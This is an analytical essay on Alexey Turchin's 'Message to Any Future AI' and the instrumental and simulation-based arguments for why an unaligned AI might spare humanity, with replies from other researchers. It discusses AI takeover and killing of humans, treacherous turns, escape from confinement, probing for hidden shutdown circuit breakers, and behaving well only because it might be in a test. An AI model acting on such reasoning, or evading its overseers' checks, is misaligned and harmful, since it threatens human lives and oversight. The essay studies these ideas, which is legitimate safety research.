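# Alexey Turchin's "Message to Any Future AI" and its instrumental arguments for sparing humanity

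## What the letter is, whom it addresses and why Turchin called it a last defence

In November 2017 Alexey Turchin, a Russian transhumanist (an advocate of using technology to overcome ageing and other biological limits), published *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter to any AI that might be built in future, and above all to one that does not care whether humans live. Its subtitle gives the thesis: "There are several instrumental reasons why exterminating humanity is not in your interest." An instrumental reason for doing something is that it helps with a goal one already has, not that it is good in itself. Turchin therefore argues that an AI can expect to get more of whatever it wants if it leaves humans alive, and he makes little attempt to persuade it that human lives matter.

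Turchin's intended reader is the paperclip maximizer, a stock example in writing about AI risk of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In his version, somebody asks it for a single paperclip, and it makes many to be sure of having made one. It turns the Earth into paperclips, people included, and then starts on the rest of the universe. It bears people no malice, but it can use the atoms in their bodies. A moral appeal would not influence such a system, so Turchin closes by claiming that it will make more paperclips if it preserves humanity.

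### The text and its versions

Turchin entered the letter in a competition on the forum LessWrong, where Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas in AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that match human ones. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the prize and had the final say. Entries had to be first published online between 3 November and 31 December 2017, and the organisers offered feedback to people who submitted early. Turchin replied that he had an unpublished text on the subject, and later posted it in the thread as his "early submission".

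That text was version 0.7, dated 25 November 2017, which he posted on LessWrong, with a summary on the EA Forum. An earlier version may already have been online. A copy of Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017) on the Russian site Proza.ru has a web address dated 9 November, though the text there is now version 0.79. The same version is on PhilArchive, the open archive of the philosophy index PhilPapers. The current file there is dated September 2021, but Turchin had put the letter on PhilPapers before 2021. He also wrote a short, undated version, *Message to an unfriendly Artificial Intelligence*, in which he asks human readers to spread the letter as widely as they can.

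Between versions 0.7 and 0.79 of *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) mostly added material. One new section covers Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle about a stranded traveller who can pay his rescuer only after the rescue, when he no longer has any reason to. Turchin casts the AI as the traveller and its human makers as the driver. He also replied to Donald Hobson, a reader who had objected that an AI which cares only about the real world can ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation. Other new passages cover the computation needed to weigh all these claims, an early AI's dependence on human-run power supplies, and the ways people treat animals. Another new section is a single sentence, a request that the AI please not kill anyone. Turchin kept the main argument and a 2017 forecast that AI able to understand simple language would appear between 2022 and 2024. He had used that forecast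 to argue that no proven general theory of AI safety would arrive in time.

Turchin acknowledges that others had written to future AIs before him. In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed promising that a future friendly AI will simulate rogue AIs (ones that have escaped human control and do not value human welfare) and switch off those that destroy humanity. The artist George Widener makes intricate pictures out of digits that he believes only a future AI will be able to solve, hoping it will keep humans for entertainment. J. Storrs Hall wrote the preface to his 2007 book *Beyond AI* as an open letter urging AIs to keep the consciences their makers gave them. Version 0.7 doesn't mention Hall, but the comments Turchin pasted at the end of version 0.79 include one from Hall pointing out that he had written such a letter ten years earlier.

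Turchin counts about forty independent arguments and sorts them into five kinds of message. In "explanation messages", he argues that obeying humans, cooperating with them and accepting being switched off would serve the AI's own goals. "AI Easter eggs", named after hidden features in software, are meant to make the AI doubt that its surroundings are real, so that it behaves as if someone were testing it. "Philosophical landmines" are problems so hard that an AI might halt while trying to solve them, and Turchin advises the AI not to read about them until it has acted on the explanations and the Easter eggs. The "great universal deal", or "AI elf", is an acausal deal, in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Humans create the AI, and in return it treats them well. In the fifth kind, about prices, Turchin argues that living humans are worth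 more to an AI than the atoms in their bodies.

In return, Turchin asks the AI at least to spare human lives and ideally to be benevolent as well, which in the letter means treating humans as a well-aligned AI would, even if only as a means to another goal. He declines to define benevolence further. He argues that every definition he knows of carries hidden assumptions, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and had longer to think. An AI that faithfully carried out a flawed definition could do great damage. Turchin instead offers hints: prevent death and unbearable suffering, do not rewrite minds against their owners' will, and aim for a world that most living people would agree is not hell. This leaves the hardest question in alignment to an AI that is assumed to be unaligned, which he admits is a gamble.

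### Whom it addresses

The letter mainly addresses what Turchin calls a Young AI, which is above human level and improving itself but not yet superintelligent. He thinks this is the most dangerous kind of AI because it lacks understanding, rival AIs are pressing it to hurry, and humans can still switch it off. The threat of shutdown gives it a motive for attacking humans that an invulnerable superintelligence would not have. He estimates that being shut down would be a billion times worse for a Young AI than going without the atoms in human bodies.

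Turchin writes that a superintelligence could reach all his conclusions without help, but perhaps only after it had made the decisions that matter, since nobody can predict how fast it would grow. He therefore wants the AI to read the arguments in the first days or minutes of its existence. Most of them took him about a year of thinking, and he estimates that an AI a hundred times faster would still need days to reach them. When a reader on the EA Forum suggested that an AI could infer much of this for itself, Turchin answered that an AI that works out that humans are worth keeping is as safe as one that reads it.

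The letter is therefore meant only for an AI clever enough to follow arguments about simulations and decision theory, but not so clever that it has already settled them. Turchin openly relies on this limit when he warns the AI that its makers may have installed secret circuit breakers that would shut it down at its first thought of revolt, and that searching for them might set them off. In version 0.79 he adds that the warning is meant for an AI that has hardly thought about disobedience and is "rather clueless" about it. An AI that had thought about it for longer might take the warning for a bluff.

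All of this assumes that the AI reads the letter. Turchin finds it plausible that any AI interested in improving itself will read everything humans have written about self-improving AI, well before it reads about unrelated subjects such as the biology of flowers. This worries him because Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom described, as a warning, how an AI might trick its owners into letting it out, copy itself across the internet and build its own infrastructure. A Young AI, prone to mistakes of interpretation, could take the warning for a recommendation. He compares this with Sonia Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint that some research on synthetic biology in effect advertises bioweapons to terrorists by making them look easy.

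Turchin lists nine ideas that a Young AI might misread in this way. Some would be dangerous if an AI took them as advice, such as the idea that the first AI must take over the world and stop its rivals, or that killing is acceptable for the sake of a better world. Others are claims about reality, including that humans do not live in a simulation, that consciousness is an illusion and that God certainly does not exist. Turchin considers these unsafe largely because they would undercut his own arguments. A Young AI that had read widely would encounter these claims as well as the letter, and would have to judge between them on their merits.

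### The last of several defences

Turchin never offered the letter as a substitute for alignment research. He places it at the bottom of a ladder of defences, which he numbers from 0:

- Level 0: prevent the creation of AI on Earth, or slow it down so that more robust methods have time to mature.
- Level 0.5: use a narrow AI, or an uploaded human mind, to prevent the creation of a general one.
- Level 1: solve alignment and give the solution to whoever builds the first AI, or build a benevolent AI first and let it take over the world. Turchin calls this the main and most workable approach, and names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as working on it.
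- Level 2: build in a system that catches a "treacherous turn", the point at which an AI that has only been feigning cooperation moves against its makers.
- Level 3: box the AI, that is, confine it so that it cannot act freely on the outside world.
- Level 4: send it messages, or use any other remote means of stopping an AI that is already at large.

Turchin puts the levels least likely to work last. He includes level 4 because a letter takes almost no effort and matters only if every earlier level has failed. Replying to Slepnev's comments on his entry, Turchin called the message "our last defense" for the case in which a paperclip maximizer is already running. In the short version, he repeats that the message does not remove the need for any other safety measure.

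This is a sound reason for writing a letter, provided the letter does no harm in cases where the upper levels would have worked. Turchin uses the same reasoning in much of what he tells the AI, arguing that even a small chance justifies acting when the stakes are enormous and acting requires very little.

Turchin gives two easily confused estimates of the message's effect, both about 1 per cent. In the summary, he says that publishing the text raises humanity's chance of survival by something of the order of 1 per cent. Near the end, he puts the probability that this message, "or other even more sophisticated messages", will turn an unsafe AI into a safer one at around 1 per cent. proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, a magazine profile from September 2021, reports only the second estimate.

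The two figures do not fit together well. If an unsafe AI has a 20 per cent chance of getting past all the other defences, and a message then has a 1 per cent chance of changing its course, the message raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points. The gain reaches a full point only if an unsafe AI is practically certain to get through, "safer" means that humanity survives, and the credit belongs to this letter rather than a better one. "Order of magnitude" allows for a gap of that size, but Turchin derives neither figure and does not explain in the letter why the chance is 1 per cent rather than a thousandth of that.

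### Where he expects it to fail, and whether it could do harm

Turchin names many cases in which messages will not work. They are useless against a process that optimises without being an agent, such as an "ascended economy" of automated firms that runs without needing people, and against "stupid" AIs. (He writes "non-superintelligent", but that would also rule out the Young AI, so he presumably means systems too limited to follow the argument.) If two AIs are fighting for control of the world, he expects only his advice to cooperate to have any effect. An AI whose makers tightly control its thinking is not free to act on what it reads. The letter will also fail to influence an AI designed to ignore Pascal's wager reasoning, which lets a very large possible gain or loss decide an action even when its probability is small. Much of the letter depends on such reasoning, and a careful designer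 might well exclude it, because an AI that accepts it can be manipulated by anyone who makes a sufficiently extravagant threat.

The last case is an AI that wrongly believes it is benevolent, such as one that equates human welfare with the largest possible number of smiles. In response to the worry that the letter might damage a good AI, Turchin concedes that the text probably has many flaws, but says that a benevolent AI would hardly start killing people because it had read that it should not. He then tells any AI that knows it is benevolent to ignore the message. This is a problem because the smile maximizer, believing itself benevolent, would ignore the message too. Stephen Holler, a physicist interviewed by proto.life, objected to the same passage, arguing that a program cannot know that it is benevolent.

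Turchin concedes other hazards without claiming to remove them. An AI that comes to believe it is in a simulation may stop serving its actual makers and try to please imaginary ones, whose wishes could be anything. It may also think so deeply about simulations within simulations that nobody can predict what it will do. One reader of a similar letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, feared that such arguments replace the risk of extinction with the risk of vast suffering, since an AI that keeps humans for its own purposes need not give them lives worth living. In version 0.79 Turchin replies to the extreme form of this fear. He argues that a paperclip maximizer would gain little from torturing humans and would spoil any chance of trading them to aliens or to the owners of a simulation. His reply does not rule out lives that are bad but fall short of torture.

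He also recognizes that if plain text can steer an AI, other people can use it for their own ends, so he tries to do so before they can. He declares that at least one of several statements about himself is true, including that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation and that he is the only source of consciousness on which the universe depends. He adds that all future "simulation prophets" are phony. He says he has to become a Russian hacker himself to keep Russian hackers from meddling with the future AI. This tactic gives an AI no reason to prefer his claims to anyone else's, and it mixes statements made for effect with arguments that he wants the AI to take seriously.

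Turchin admits that publishing the letter is an instance of what Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse, in which many people could each take a step on their own and the one who takes it tends to be the one who most overrates its benefits. He answers that he sees nobody who could send a better message, and that he is open to improving it in later versions. Any unilateralist could give the first answer. On the second, Turchin tells the AI in the opening lines to use the latest version he has authorised, or after his death the one authorised by a "person X" whose identity the AI is supposed to work out. But version 0.7 is still on LessWrong, so an AI that reads everything will read it too.

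## The cost of sparing humans and the option value of keeping them

Turchin sets out the AI's choice as a sum of three benefits and two costs. In shortened notation:

U = S + H + D − R − A

U is what the AI gains by preserving humans, in whatever units it values. The other terms are:

- S: the value of satisfying the owners of the simulation, if the AI is in one
- H: the value of every other use it might have for humans
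- D: the value of keeping its side of the acausal deal with its makers
- R: the value of removing for good any risk that humans pose
- A: the value of humans' atoms and of the place where they live

The AI has a reason to spare humans only while U is above zero. Turchin needs U to stay above zero throughout the AI's existence, because an AI that finds it negative even briefly may act on that result irreversibly. He expects both the cost of sparing humans and the value of keeping them to shrink as the AI grows. Once it has colonised half the Galaxy, it doesn't need the Earth's atoms and humans are no danger to it, but they may not be much use to it either. He concedes that he is comparing two very small quantities.

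In the same passage, Turchin thinks it "safe to say" that humans are worth 1 per cent of all the resources an AI could ever have. If that were right, the case for sparing them would be nearly settled, since 1 per cent is a billion times the share he thinks keeping them would require. But the only term he actually calculates is A. He gives no derivation for the 1 per cent figure, and it is hard to reconcile with his description of human utility as "small and speculative".

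### What sparing humans would cost

Turchin allows 10 tons of material for each person. That comes to about 100 billion tons for everyone, if one rounds the population up to 10 billion. The Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²¹ tons, and he takes it to be half of the solid matter within easy reach in the inner solar system, which makes the whole stock 1.2 × 10²² tons. The share needed to house humanity is then

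10¹¹ ÷ (1.2 × 10²²) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹²

or a little under one part in 10¹¹ (a hundred billion).

Turchin's figure of 10 tons per person is a guess about how well an AI could build. He compares it with the International Space Station, which he puts at 300 tons for a crew of six, or 50 tons each. At that rate humanity would need 500 billion tons, about 4 parts in 10¹¹. One reader, whose comments he appended to version 0.79, pointed out that the station cannot feed its own crew, but thought making food chemically with solar power would not add much weight. The fraction is so small that an error of this size hardly matters.

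Turchin calls this figure the price of humans' atoms, but it covers a space station for them to live in. The station would weigh about 100 times as much as all human bodies, which he estimates at 1 billion tons. Keeping the Earth instead would take half of the stock, 60 billion times more than the station. He admits that this way of preserving humans takes the most resources, and that if an AI is in a hurry to build a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around the Sun), the planet is "doomed", possibly even if the AI is benevolent. He still asks the AI to keep the Earth, because asteroids may be easier to mine than a planet with strong gravity, and because such an unusual planet may hold useful information.

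An AI that spared humans would probably lose more through delay than through the matter it set aside for them. The same reader estimated that saving humans might delay the AI's expansion into space by a month. Because stars are burning out and the universe is expanding, an AI that starts later reaches less of it. The reader put this loss at one part in 10 billion, roughly ten times the loss from providing the habitat. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), also thinks that delay would be the largest loss. He expects a delay of less than a month, and very probably less than a year, with a loss well below a billionth of what the AIs would eventually control. He thinks that even preserving the Earth would probably use less than a billionth. These fractions are so small because he counts everything the AIs will ever reach, across many galaxies, while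 Turchin counts only the inner solar system.

All these estimates assume that the AI has no rivals, but a Young AI does have rivals, and Turchin writes that every day may give it an advantage over them. Paul Christiano, replying to Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, considered such competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Going a few days faster adds almost nothing to the total resources that AIs can collect, but it can give one AI a much larger share. The kind of AI that the letter mainly addresses therefore loses the most by sparing humans. Turchin also concedes that human bodies are a handy source of carbon for an AI that has little else, and for this early period he relies on the argument that the AI may be in a simulation.

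Turchin also asks for more than survival. He estimates that treating humans benevolently would take one part in a million of the AI's resources, 100,000 times what the habitat would take. For an AI that runs a galaxy, that is the energy of 100,000 stars. In the acausal deal he raises the figure to at least one part in a thousand, or 100 million stars, without explaining the increase. A reader could accept that survival would take almost none of the AI's resources without agreeing to either of the larger shares.

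### Whether a cheap favour is worth doing

An AI has no reason to give up even a small share of its resources to spare humans unless it gets something in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), against people who expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He calculates that an AI with a Dyson sphere would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, would lose the same share by giving someone $77, and he doesn't hand out $77 on request. If he did, his wanting to would explain the gift far better than his fortune would. Similarly, an AI that wanted to keep everyone alive could do so in a much smaller solar system, since a human body runs on about 100 watts and all of humanity would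 need about 800 gigawatts.

Yudkowsky doesn't think trade would help either. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both countries continue to exist. Horses were still sent to the glue factory after cars arrived, because feeding a horse is not always profitable for its owner. Similarly, an AI might gain more from using sunlight itself than from anything humans could make with it.

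Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued that an indifferent AI could take both the Sun and the living things on Earth. He expects it to do so as long as plants and animals contain more energy than the AI would use to collect it. Everyone would freeze even if the AI took only the sunlight.

Several readers of Yudkowsky's post found the comparison with Arnault unfair, because humans would be asking to keep a home they already have. That might matter to a mind with some notion of property or fairness, but not to a paperclip maximizer, which can use the iron regardless of who was there first.

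Turchin does not make the mistake that Yudkowsky criticizes, because he lists the benefits of sparing humans as well as the resources it would take. But needing few resources strengthens the argument for only some of those benefits. Suppose that killing humans brings a probability p of losing everything, perhaps because somebody then switches the AI off. Sparing them is then worth up to a fraction p of the AI's resources, however large those are. If it takes one part in 10¹¹, it is well worth it even when p is only one in a billion. Benevolence is worthwhile only if p exceeds one in a million, and the deal only if p exceeds one in a thousand.

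Suppose that humans are merely useful for some job, such as sorting garbage, which is one of Turchin's suggestions. This benefit has a fixed size, and the AI will compare it with what else it could make from 100 billion tons of matter. That is enough for 10¹⁷ paperclips at a gram each. It doesn't matter that these would be a tiny fraction of all the paperclips the AI will ever make.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a similar objection. The commenter argued that a billionth of the reachable galaxies is still a whole galaxy, and that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he had in mind AIs that would give up a billionth of their resources for human survival. He agreed that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter, as a paperclip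 maximizer does, would not.

Christiano is more hopeful, for a reason that has little to do with instrumental benefits. He thinks that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a very faint preference about humans, in either direction, would decide whether it spared them. He argues that humanity would spend far more than a trillionth of its own resources, or about $100 a year, on protecting the environment or on respecting gods that people are fairly sure do not exist. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would have no such preferences, and puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50 per cent. Greenblatt later estimated that a takeover would carry a 25 per cent chance of extinction and kill about half of all people on average.

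Soares replied that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans and then build an improved facsimile of them, which he would not count as survival. But if Christiano is right about how messy an AI's preferences are likely to be, the letter's arithmetic could show an AI with a slight regard for humans how few resources it would need to act on that regard. The paperclip maximizer, by definition, has no such regard, so it would have to benefit from sparing humans.

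### Keeping the option open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open when later knowledge might change which choice is best. It provides Turchin with a benefit that doesn't depend on anybody watching the AI. His argument has four premises:

1. Killing humanity is irreversible.
2. The AI will go on learning, and may change its mind about what humans are worth.
3. There are several ways in which humans could turn out to be useful.
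4. Keeping them in the meantime costs very little.

Turchin concludes that the AI should put off every irreversible act until it has finished improving itself or has a complete model of the universe, whichever comes first. One reply to Yudkowsky's post compares this to keeping an inherited art object that costs perhaps a dollar a year to store and has a small chance of someday selling for a great deal.

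The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Turchin thinks that an AI will want to know what other AIs it may meet in space, and that it could find out by repeatedly simulating the histories of civilisations like ours. This would also help it explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has yet seen any aliens. Humans would be the best evidence for such simulations. Each person also carries unique information, which the AI could use or trade to aliens or a benevolent AI. And since humans gave the AI its goal, they may be the only ones who can correct it if it has misunderstood, for example if it makes many paperclips when they wanted only one.

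An AI that had only just begun to understand the world would be foolish to rule all of this out. But the argument gives it a reason to preserve the option, and a reason to spare humans only if keeping them takes fewer resources than any other way of preserving it. Vladimir Slepnev, one of the prize's judges, told Turchin that any case for keeping humans for their intellectual value would justify keeping only a handful of "lab rats". Turchin replied that life as a lab rat might feel like living in an extremely interesting and beautiful simulation, so it would not be the worst outcome. This concedes that the argument would leave nearly everyone unprotected. Turchin's own figures support Slepnev's point, since he estimates that a base of a few thousand tons would support a small group, compared with 100 billion tons for all of humanity.

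In December 2017 a Russian reader went further, arguing that an AI could store a few million samples of DNA, or eggs and sperm, using fewer resources than it would take to feed humanity, and restart the species whenever it liked, on any planet or in a virtual world. Turchin thanked him for one of the first sensible comments he had received, but replied only to the part about simulations. DNA does not record anybody's memories, so a sample bank would lose the unique information on which the argument partly rests. Brain scans might preserve it. Turchin thinks a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold all the data about humans that an AI would need, and Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their minds) would take perhaps a trillionth of an AI's resources.

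Turchin concedes much of this in a section headed "Kill us in a reversible way". If the AI has to kill humanity, he asks it to do so as late as possible, quickly and painlessly, and to freeze people's brains or at least scan them. Elsewhere he suggests it could "borrow" human atoms by uploading everyone and rebuilding the Earth later, when resources are cheaper. These requests are sensible if the AI has already decided to kill humanity, but an AI that reads them will learn that it can satisfy the whole option-value argument by keeping an archive instead of living people.

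The argument is stronger for a Young AI that cannot yet scan a brain, or cannot tell whether a scan has captured everything that might later matter. For such an AI, living people are the only complete record, so it has a reason to wait until its scanner works.

### Humans as a threat

Waiting is also dangerous for the AI if humans might switch it off in the meantime. Turchin replies that an attempt at mass killing would provoke the resistance the AI fears, and that AIs inclined to hostility are likely to be caught early. He adds that the AI could do better by selling people treatments for ageing in exchange for what it wants, or could make itself indestructible and leave humans alone.

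In version 0.79, Turchin added a reply about timing. As long as humans can hurt the AI, it depends on electricity and equipment they provide, so killing them would kill it too. Once it no longer needs them, presumably because it has moved into a cloud of microscopic robots somewhere in the ocean, even nuclear weapons cannot reach it. Turchin concludes that the period in which the AI is independent of humans but still vulnerable to them is very short and probably does not exist.

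This seems too quick, because power stations and chip factories employ a small part of humanity, and an AI that needed their staff would not need everyone else. An AI with enough robots to run a few power stations could do without people while still being vulnerable to a missile strike. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought a lethal virus would be the simplest way for an AI in roughly this position to secure the rest of its plan. Greenblatt replied, much as Turchin does, that killing on that scale could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that kept quiet could go on gaining power.

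Soares points out that humans would remain dangerous even after the AI stopped depending on them, because people who have built one superintelligence can build another, and the second might be able to hurt an AI that no human weapon can touch. He thinks it would be easier to take humans apart than to monitor them forever. Carl Shulman, a researcher who agreed with most of Christiano's reply, answered that several AI police officers for each human would use little energy compared with the human's body. That seems right for an AI that already controls the world, but it doesn't help with a weak one. Christiano expects that weak AIs might kill a great many people during a takeover because they have no other way to be sure of controlling them. Greenblatt likewise thinks that a very small motive for sparing humans would probably not prevent such deaths. R in Turchin's equation is therefore largest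 when the AI has the fewest resources to spare.

### Adding up forty weak arguments

Turchin knows that most of his arguments are weak and relies on their number. If forty independent arguments each had a 1 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. If sparing humans takes a millionth of the AI's resources or less, even a far smaller chance could justify sparing them, provided the AI has a lot at stake if that argument is right. This is the reasoning of Pascal's wager, though Turchin points out that some of his probabilities are not small, especially the probability that the AI is in a simulation.

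Many of the forty arguments share assumptions. Several work only if the AI is in a simulation, and several others only if aliens or other AIs exist and take an interest in humans. If one of these assumptions is false, every argument that depends on it fails, so their combined weight is less than their number suggests.

The standard objection to Pascal's wager is that every remote possibility is cancelled by an opposite one. Here, any small chance that humans will prove invaluable would be offset by a small chance that they will rebel. Turchin replies that the two sides are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares humans can still kill them later if it finds a reason to, whereas killing them gives up half of its possible futures. The AI can also reduce the risk from living humans as far as it likes. He adds that working out whether it is in a simulation might take the AI more computing power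 than it would gain from human atoms. If it leaves humans alive, it can put the question off until it is the size of a galaxy.

The option value argument is a good reply to the claim that the unknowns balance. If an AI has no idea which way the evidence will turn out and loses nothing by waiting, it should wait. But waiting can also have irreversible results. A Young AI that humans switch off can't act later, and galaxies that drift out of reach during a month's delay stay out of reach permanently.

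Turchin also says that Pascal's original wager requires a person to act, whereas an AI can spare humanity by doing nothing. That is true of an AI that stays in its box, but if an AI is building a Dyson sphere, people will die from the construction unless it takes steps to keep them alive.

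## Being watched: simulation tests and reputation with other AIs

An AI with no use for humans may still want to please someone who cares how it treats them. Turchin suggests two candidates: the owners of a simulation the AI may be living in, and other AIs in the real world that may one day deal with it.

### Nelson's promise

Rolf Nelson presented the idea to the SL4 mailing list in 2007. He asked readers to imagine two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has absorbed the internet and invented self-replicating nanobots, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware. Nelson asked how a person in 2007 might deter the rogue AI, assuming that nobody could make the good future more likely.

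His answer was a loud public promise:

1. If the friendly AI arrives, Nelson will ask it in about 2050 to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead, with the same goals, beliefs and observations.
2. He will run the copy until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity.
3. If it attacks, he will pull the plug, and it will never finish C.
4. If it relents, rewrites its code to become friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate C, he will let it finish.

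A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read the promise. It couldn't tell whether it was the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050, so it would have some reason to behave as the copy should. Nelson expected this to work with "low (but non-zero!) probability". He also promised to ask the friendly AI which promise would have been most effective, and then to act as if he had made that one.

Nelson chose a goal for his rogue AI that suits his argument. The digits of C are the same inside a simulation as outside, so the copy can achieve its goal without leaving the simulation. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, may not count simulated paperclips toward its goal.

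Turchin sees several ways for a rogue AI to dismiss the promise. It might doubt that Nelson would ever get to instruct a friendly AI, that a friendly AI could reconstruct a rogue one it had never met, or that anyone would build a friendly AI at all. His own plan therefore doesn't depend on Nelson. One friendly AI anywhere in the universe could run the tests, and he asks any that reads the letter to simulate huge numbers of the likeliest rogue AIs and punish those that do not treat humans well. He expects a friendly AI to put far more resources into this contest than a rogue one would, because human welfare is its main goal, while the rogue AI could end the contest by giving up a millionth of its resources. Tests might also happen without any promise, because developers test their products, and an AI that designs a successor will want to know whether the successor would turn on it.

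Turchin also wants the AI to be unsure how many simulations it is inside. An AI apparently built in China might be an American AI in a simulated China, or a Chinese AI two levels down. If it broke out of one level, it might only reach the next, while somebody on a third level watched. Turchin asks developers who test AIs in simulations to choose the number of levels at random and to make the last few about equally realistic. He thinks a public statement that they might do this would create enough doubt even if nobody built the levels. But anyone can make such a statement, so it gives an AI little evidence about what developers do.

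### The 5,000-fold return

Turchin puts minimum probabilities on three claims, each of which takes the previous one for granted:

- The AI is in a simulation: 0.5.
- The simulation is testing its behaviour: 0.1.
- The test is mainly about whether it is violent towards its creators: 0.1.

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

Turchin bases the 0.5 on Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Simulated worlds need far fewer resources than real ones, so if advanced civilisations make many of them, most observers who seem to live before superintelligence are in a simulation. Turchin thinks this applies especially to the first AI, because later superintelligences would want to rerun such an important event and see how it could go wrong. He does not derive either of the 0.1 figures.

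If failing the test means losing everything, a 0.5 per cent chance of failing is as bad as a certain loss of 0.5 per cent of the AI's resources. Benevolence takes one part in a million, so the AI gets back

0.005 ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 5,000

times what it gives up. For merely keeping humans alive in a space habitat, which takes about 8 × 10⁻¹² of the resources he counts, the ratio would be about 600 million. An AI could therefore think Turchin's probability far too high and still decide to spare people.

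The calculation is more sensitive to what the owners of the simulation would do. Turchin assumes a simulated AI has as much to lose as a real one, but it can lose only what the owners would have let it keep. For benevolence to be worthwhile, what they let it keep must be worth at least one five-thousandth of what the AI would control in the real world. If the owners switch off every copy once they have their result, the AI gains nothing by passing the test.

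The AI also has to be able to pass the test. Turchin thinks a serious test would look for kindness that does not depend on being watched, and he writes that "only generous altruism is counted". He compares this with the religious idea that God leaves just enough evidence to make faith possible. A paperclip maximizer that spared humans because of the letter would be doing so to get more paperclips, and an examiner who could read its reasoning would fail it. The argument works only if the examiners judge conduct rather than motives, or accept an AI that has changed its own goals for selfish reasons, as Nelson would have done.

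Finally, the AI has to think it is more likely to be rewarded for kindness than for the opposite. In a 2022 post on decision theory, Nate Soares asked why the simulation's owners would not reward a paperclip maximizer for being good at making paperclips, or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. Turchin's case for the 0.5 makes this objection harder to answer, because a superintelligence that reran history to see how AI goes wrong would want its subjects to behave naturally. Still, the two possibilities would have to balance almost exactly to cancel out. If the stakes are as Turchin describes, a difference of more than one in a million in favour of kindness is enough.

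### An AI that values only the real world

Donald Hobson objects that if a rogue AI values only the real world, nothing it does in a simulation matters to it, so it should act as though its surroundings are real even if it suspects otherwise. Neither Nelson's threat to pull the plug nor Turchin's threat of a "personal hell" would deter such an AI.

One of Turchin's replies is that there may be no real world outside the simulations, but to accept this the AI would have to give up the assumption its goal depends on. His better reply is that developers will normally test an AI in a simulation before they release it, and an AI that misbehaves there will never reach the real world. An AI that wants real paperclips therefore has a reason to pass the test. This argument works for tests that lead to a release, but a friendly AI in the distant future would presumably never release the rogue AIs it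 simulates.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, fills this gap by having the simulators reward the AI with real planets. He proposes that if humanity solves alignment and spreads across the universe, it should simulate many civilisations on the verge of building AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of them, the simulators watch whether it prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, leaves people alone, and modifies itself so that it can never harm them. It must do all this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. If it succeeds, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, it gets at most a server to run on.

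An AI that follows this policy gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. The bet is good if the probability of being in such a simulation is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. At Turchin's 0.5 per cent, the simulators would have to offer about 200 planets. Matolcsi says both the number of planets and the number of simulations can be adjusted.

The self-modification in Matolcsi's scheme also deals with a problem that Turchin handles awkwardly. An AI that has colonised half a galaxy can be fairly sure that nobody is simulating all of it, and might then stop being kind. Turchin suggests that a simulation could deceive an AI about its own size, so even an apparently galactic AI should worry. Under Matolcsi's scheme, an AI that later becomes certain its world is real can no longer harm people.

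Matolcsi was answering Soares, who rejects threats on principle because an agent that gives in to them encourages others to make them. A well-designed agent therefore ignores threats, including threats to create copies of an AI and punish them. Turchin's version is open to this objection, and Nelson's may be too. Matolcsi avoids it by offering a reward and insisting that even an uncooperative AI should end up glad that it exists.

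Matolcsi also quotes other doubts from Soares. The resources offered to the AI have to come from histories in which humans succeed, and these may be extremely rare. If success required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, its chance would be about 3 in 10²³, and the survivors could hardly secure one star for the others even by giving up everything they had. Matolcsi replies that an AI should consider all civilisations roughly like ours, including those that diverged from our history 200 years ago, and not just those in our present predicament. Some of them may have been much better prepared. That seems reasonable, though neither Soares nor Matolcsi can measure how common such civilisations are.

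The survivors also might not keep their promise. Wei Dai, commenting on Matolcsi's post, compared it to a child's vow to spend all his adult wealth on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore. Turchin replied that a Young AI would not know whether the promise would be kept either, would put the chance at 0.5 and would still accept. If the AI already thought it was probably in a simulation, halving the expected reward would not ruin an offer of ten planets for one. But 0.5 is the guess of an AI that knows nothing about the people making the promise, and this AI would have read a great deal about them.

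### Hints, experiments and counter-simulations

Turchin lists coincidences that might suggest a simulation. The Sun and the Moon look the same size from Earth, and the Chelyabinsk meteorite fell on the day in 2013 when an unrelated asteroid made its closest approach. A reader of Turchin's version 0.7 objected that a sensible examiner would leave no hints. The test is meant to find out what the AI does when it cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, and an AI that learned to behave well only when it noticed hints would be disastrous in the real world. Turchin answered that the hints should be just strong enough to create doubt, then fell back on Nelson's promise, which creates doubt without any clue inside the simulation.

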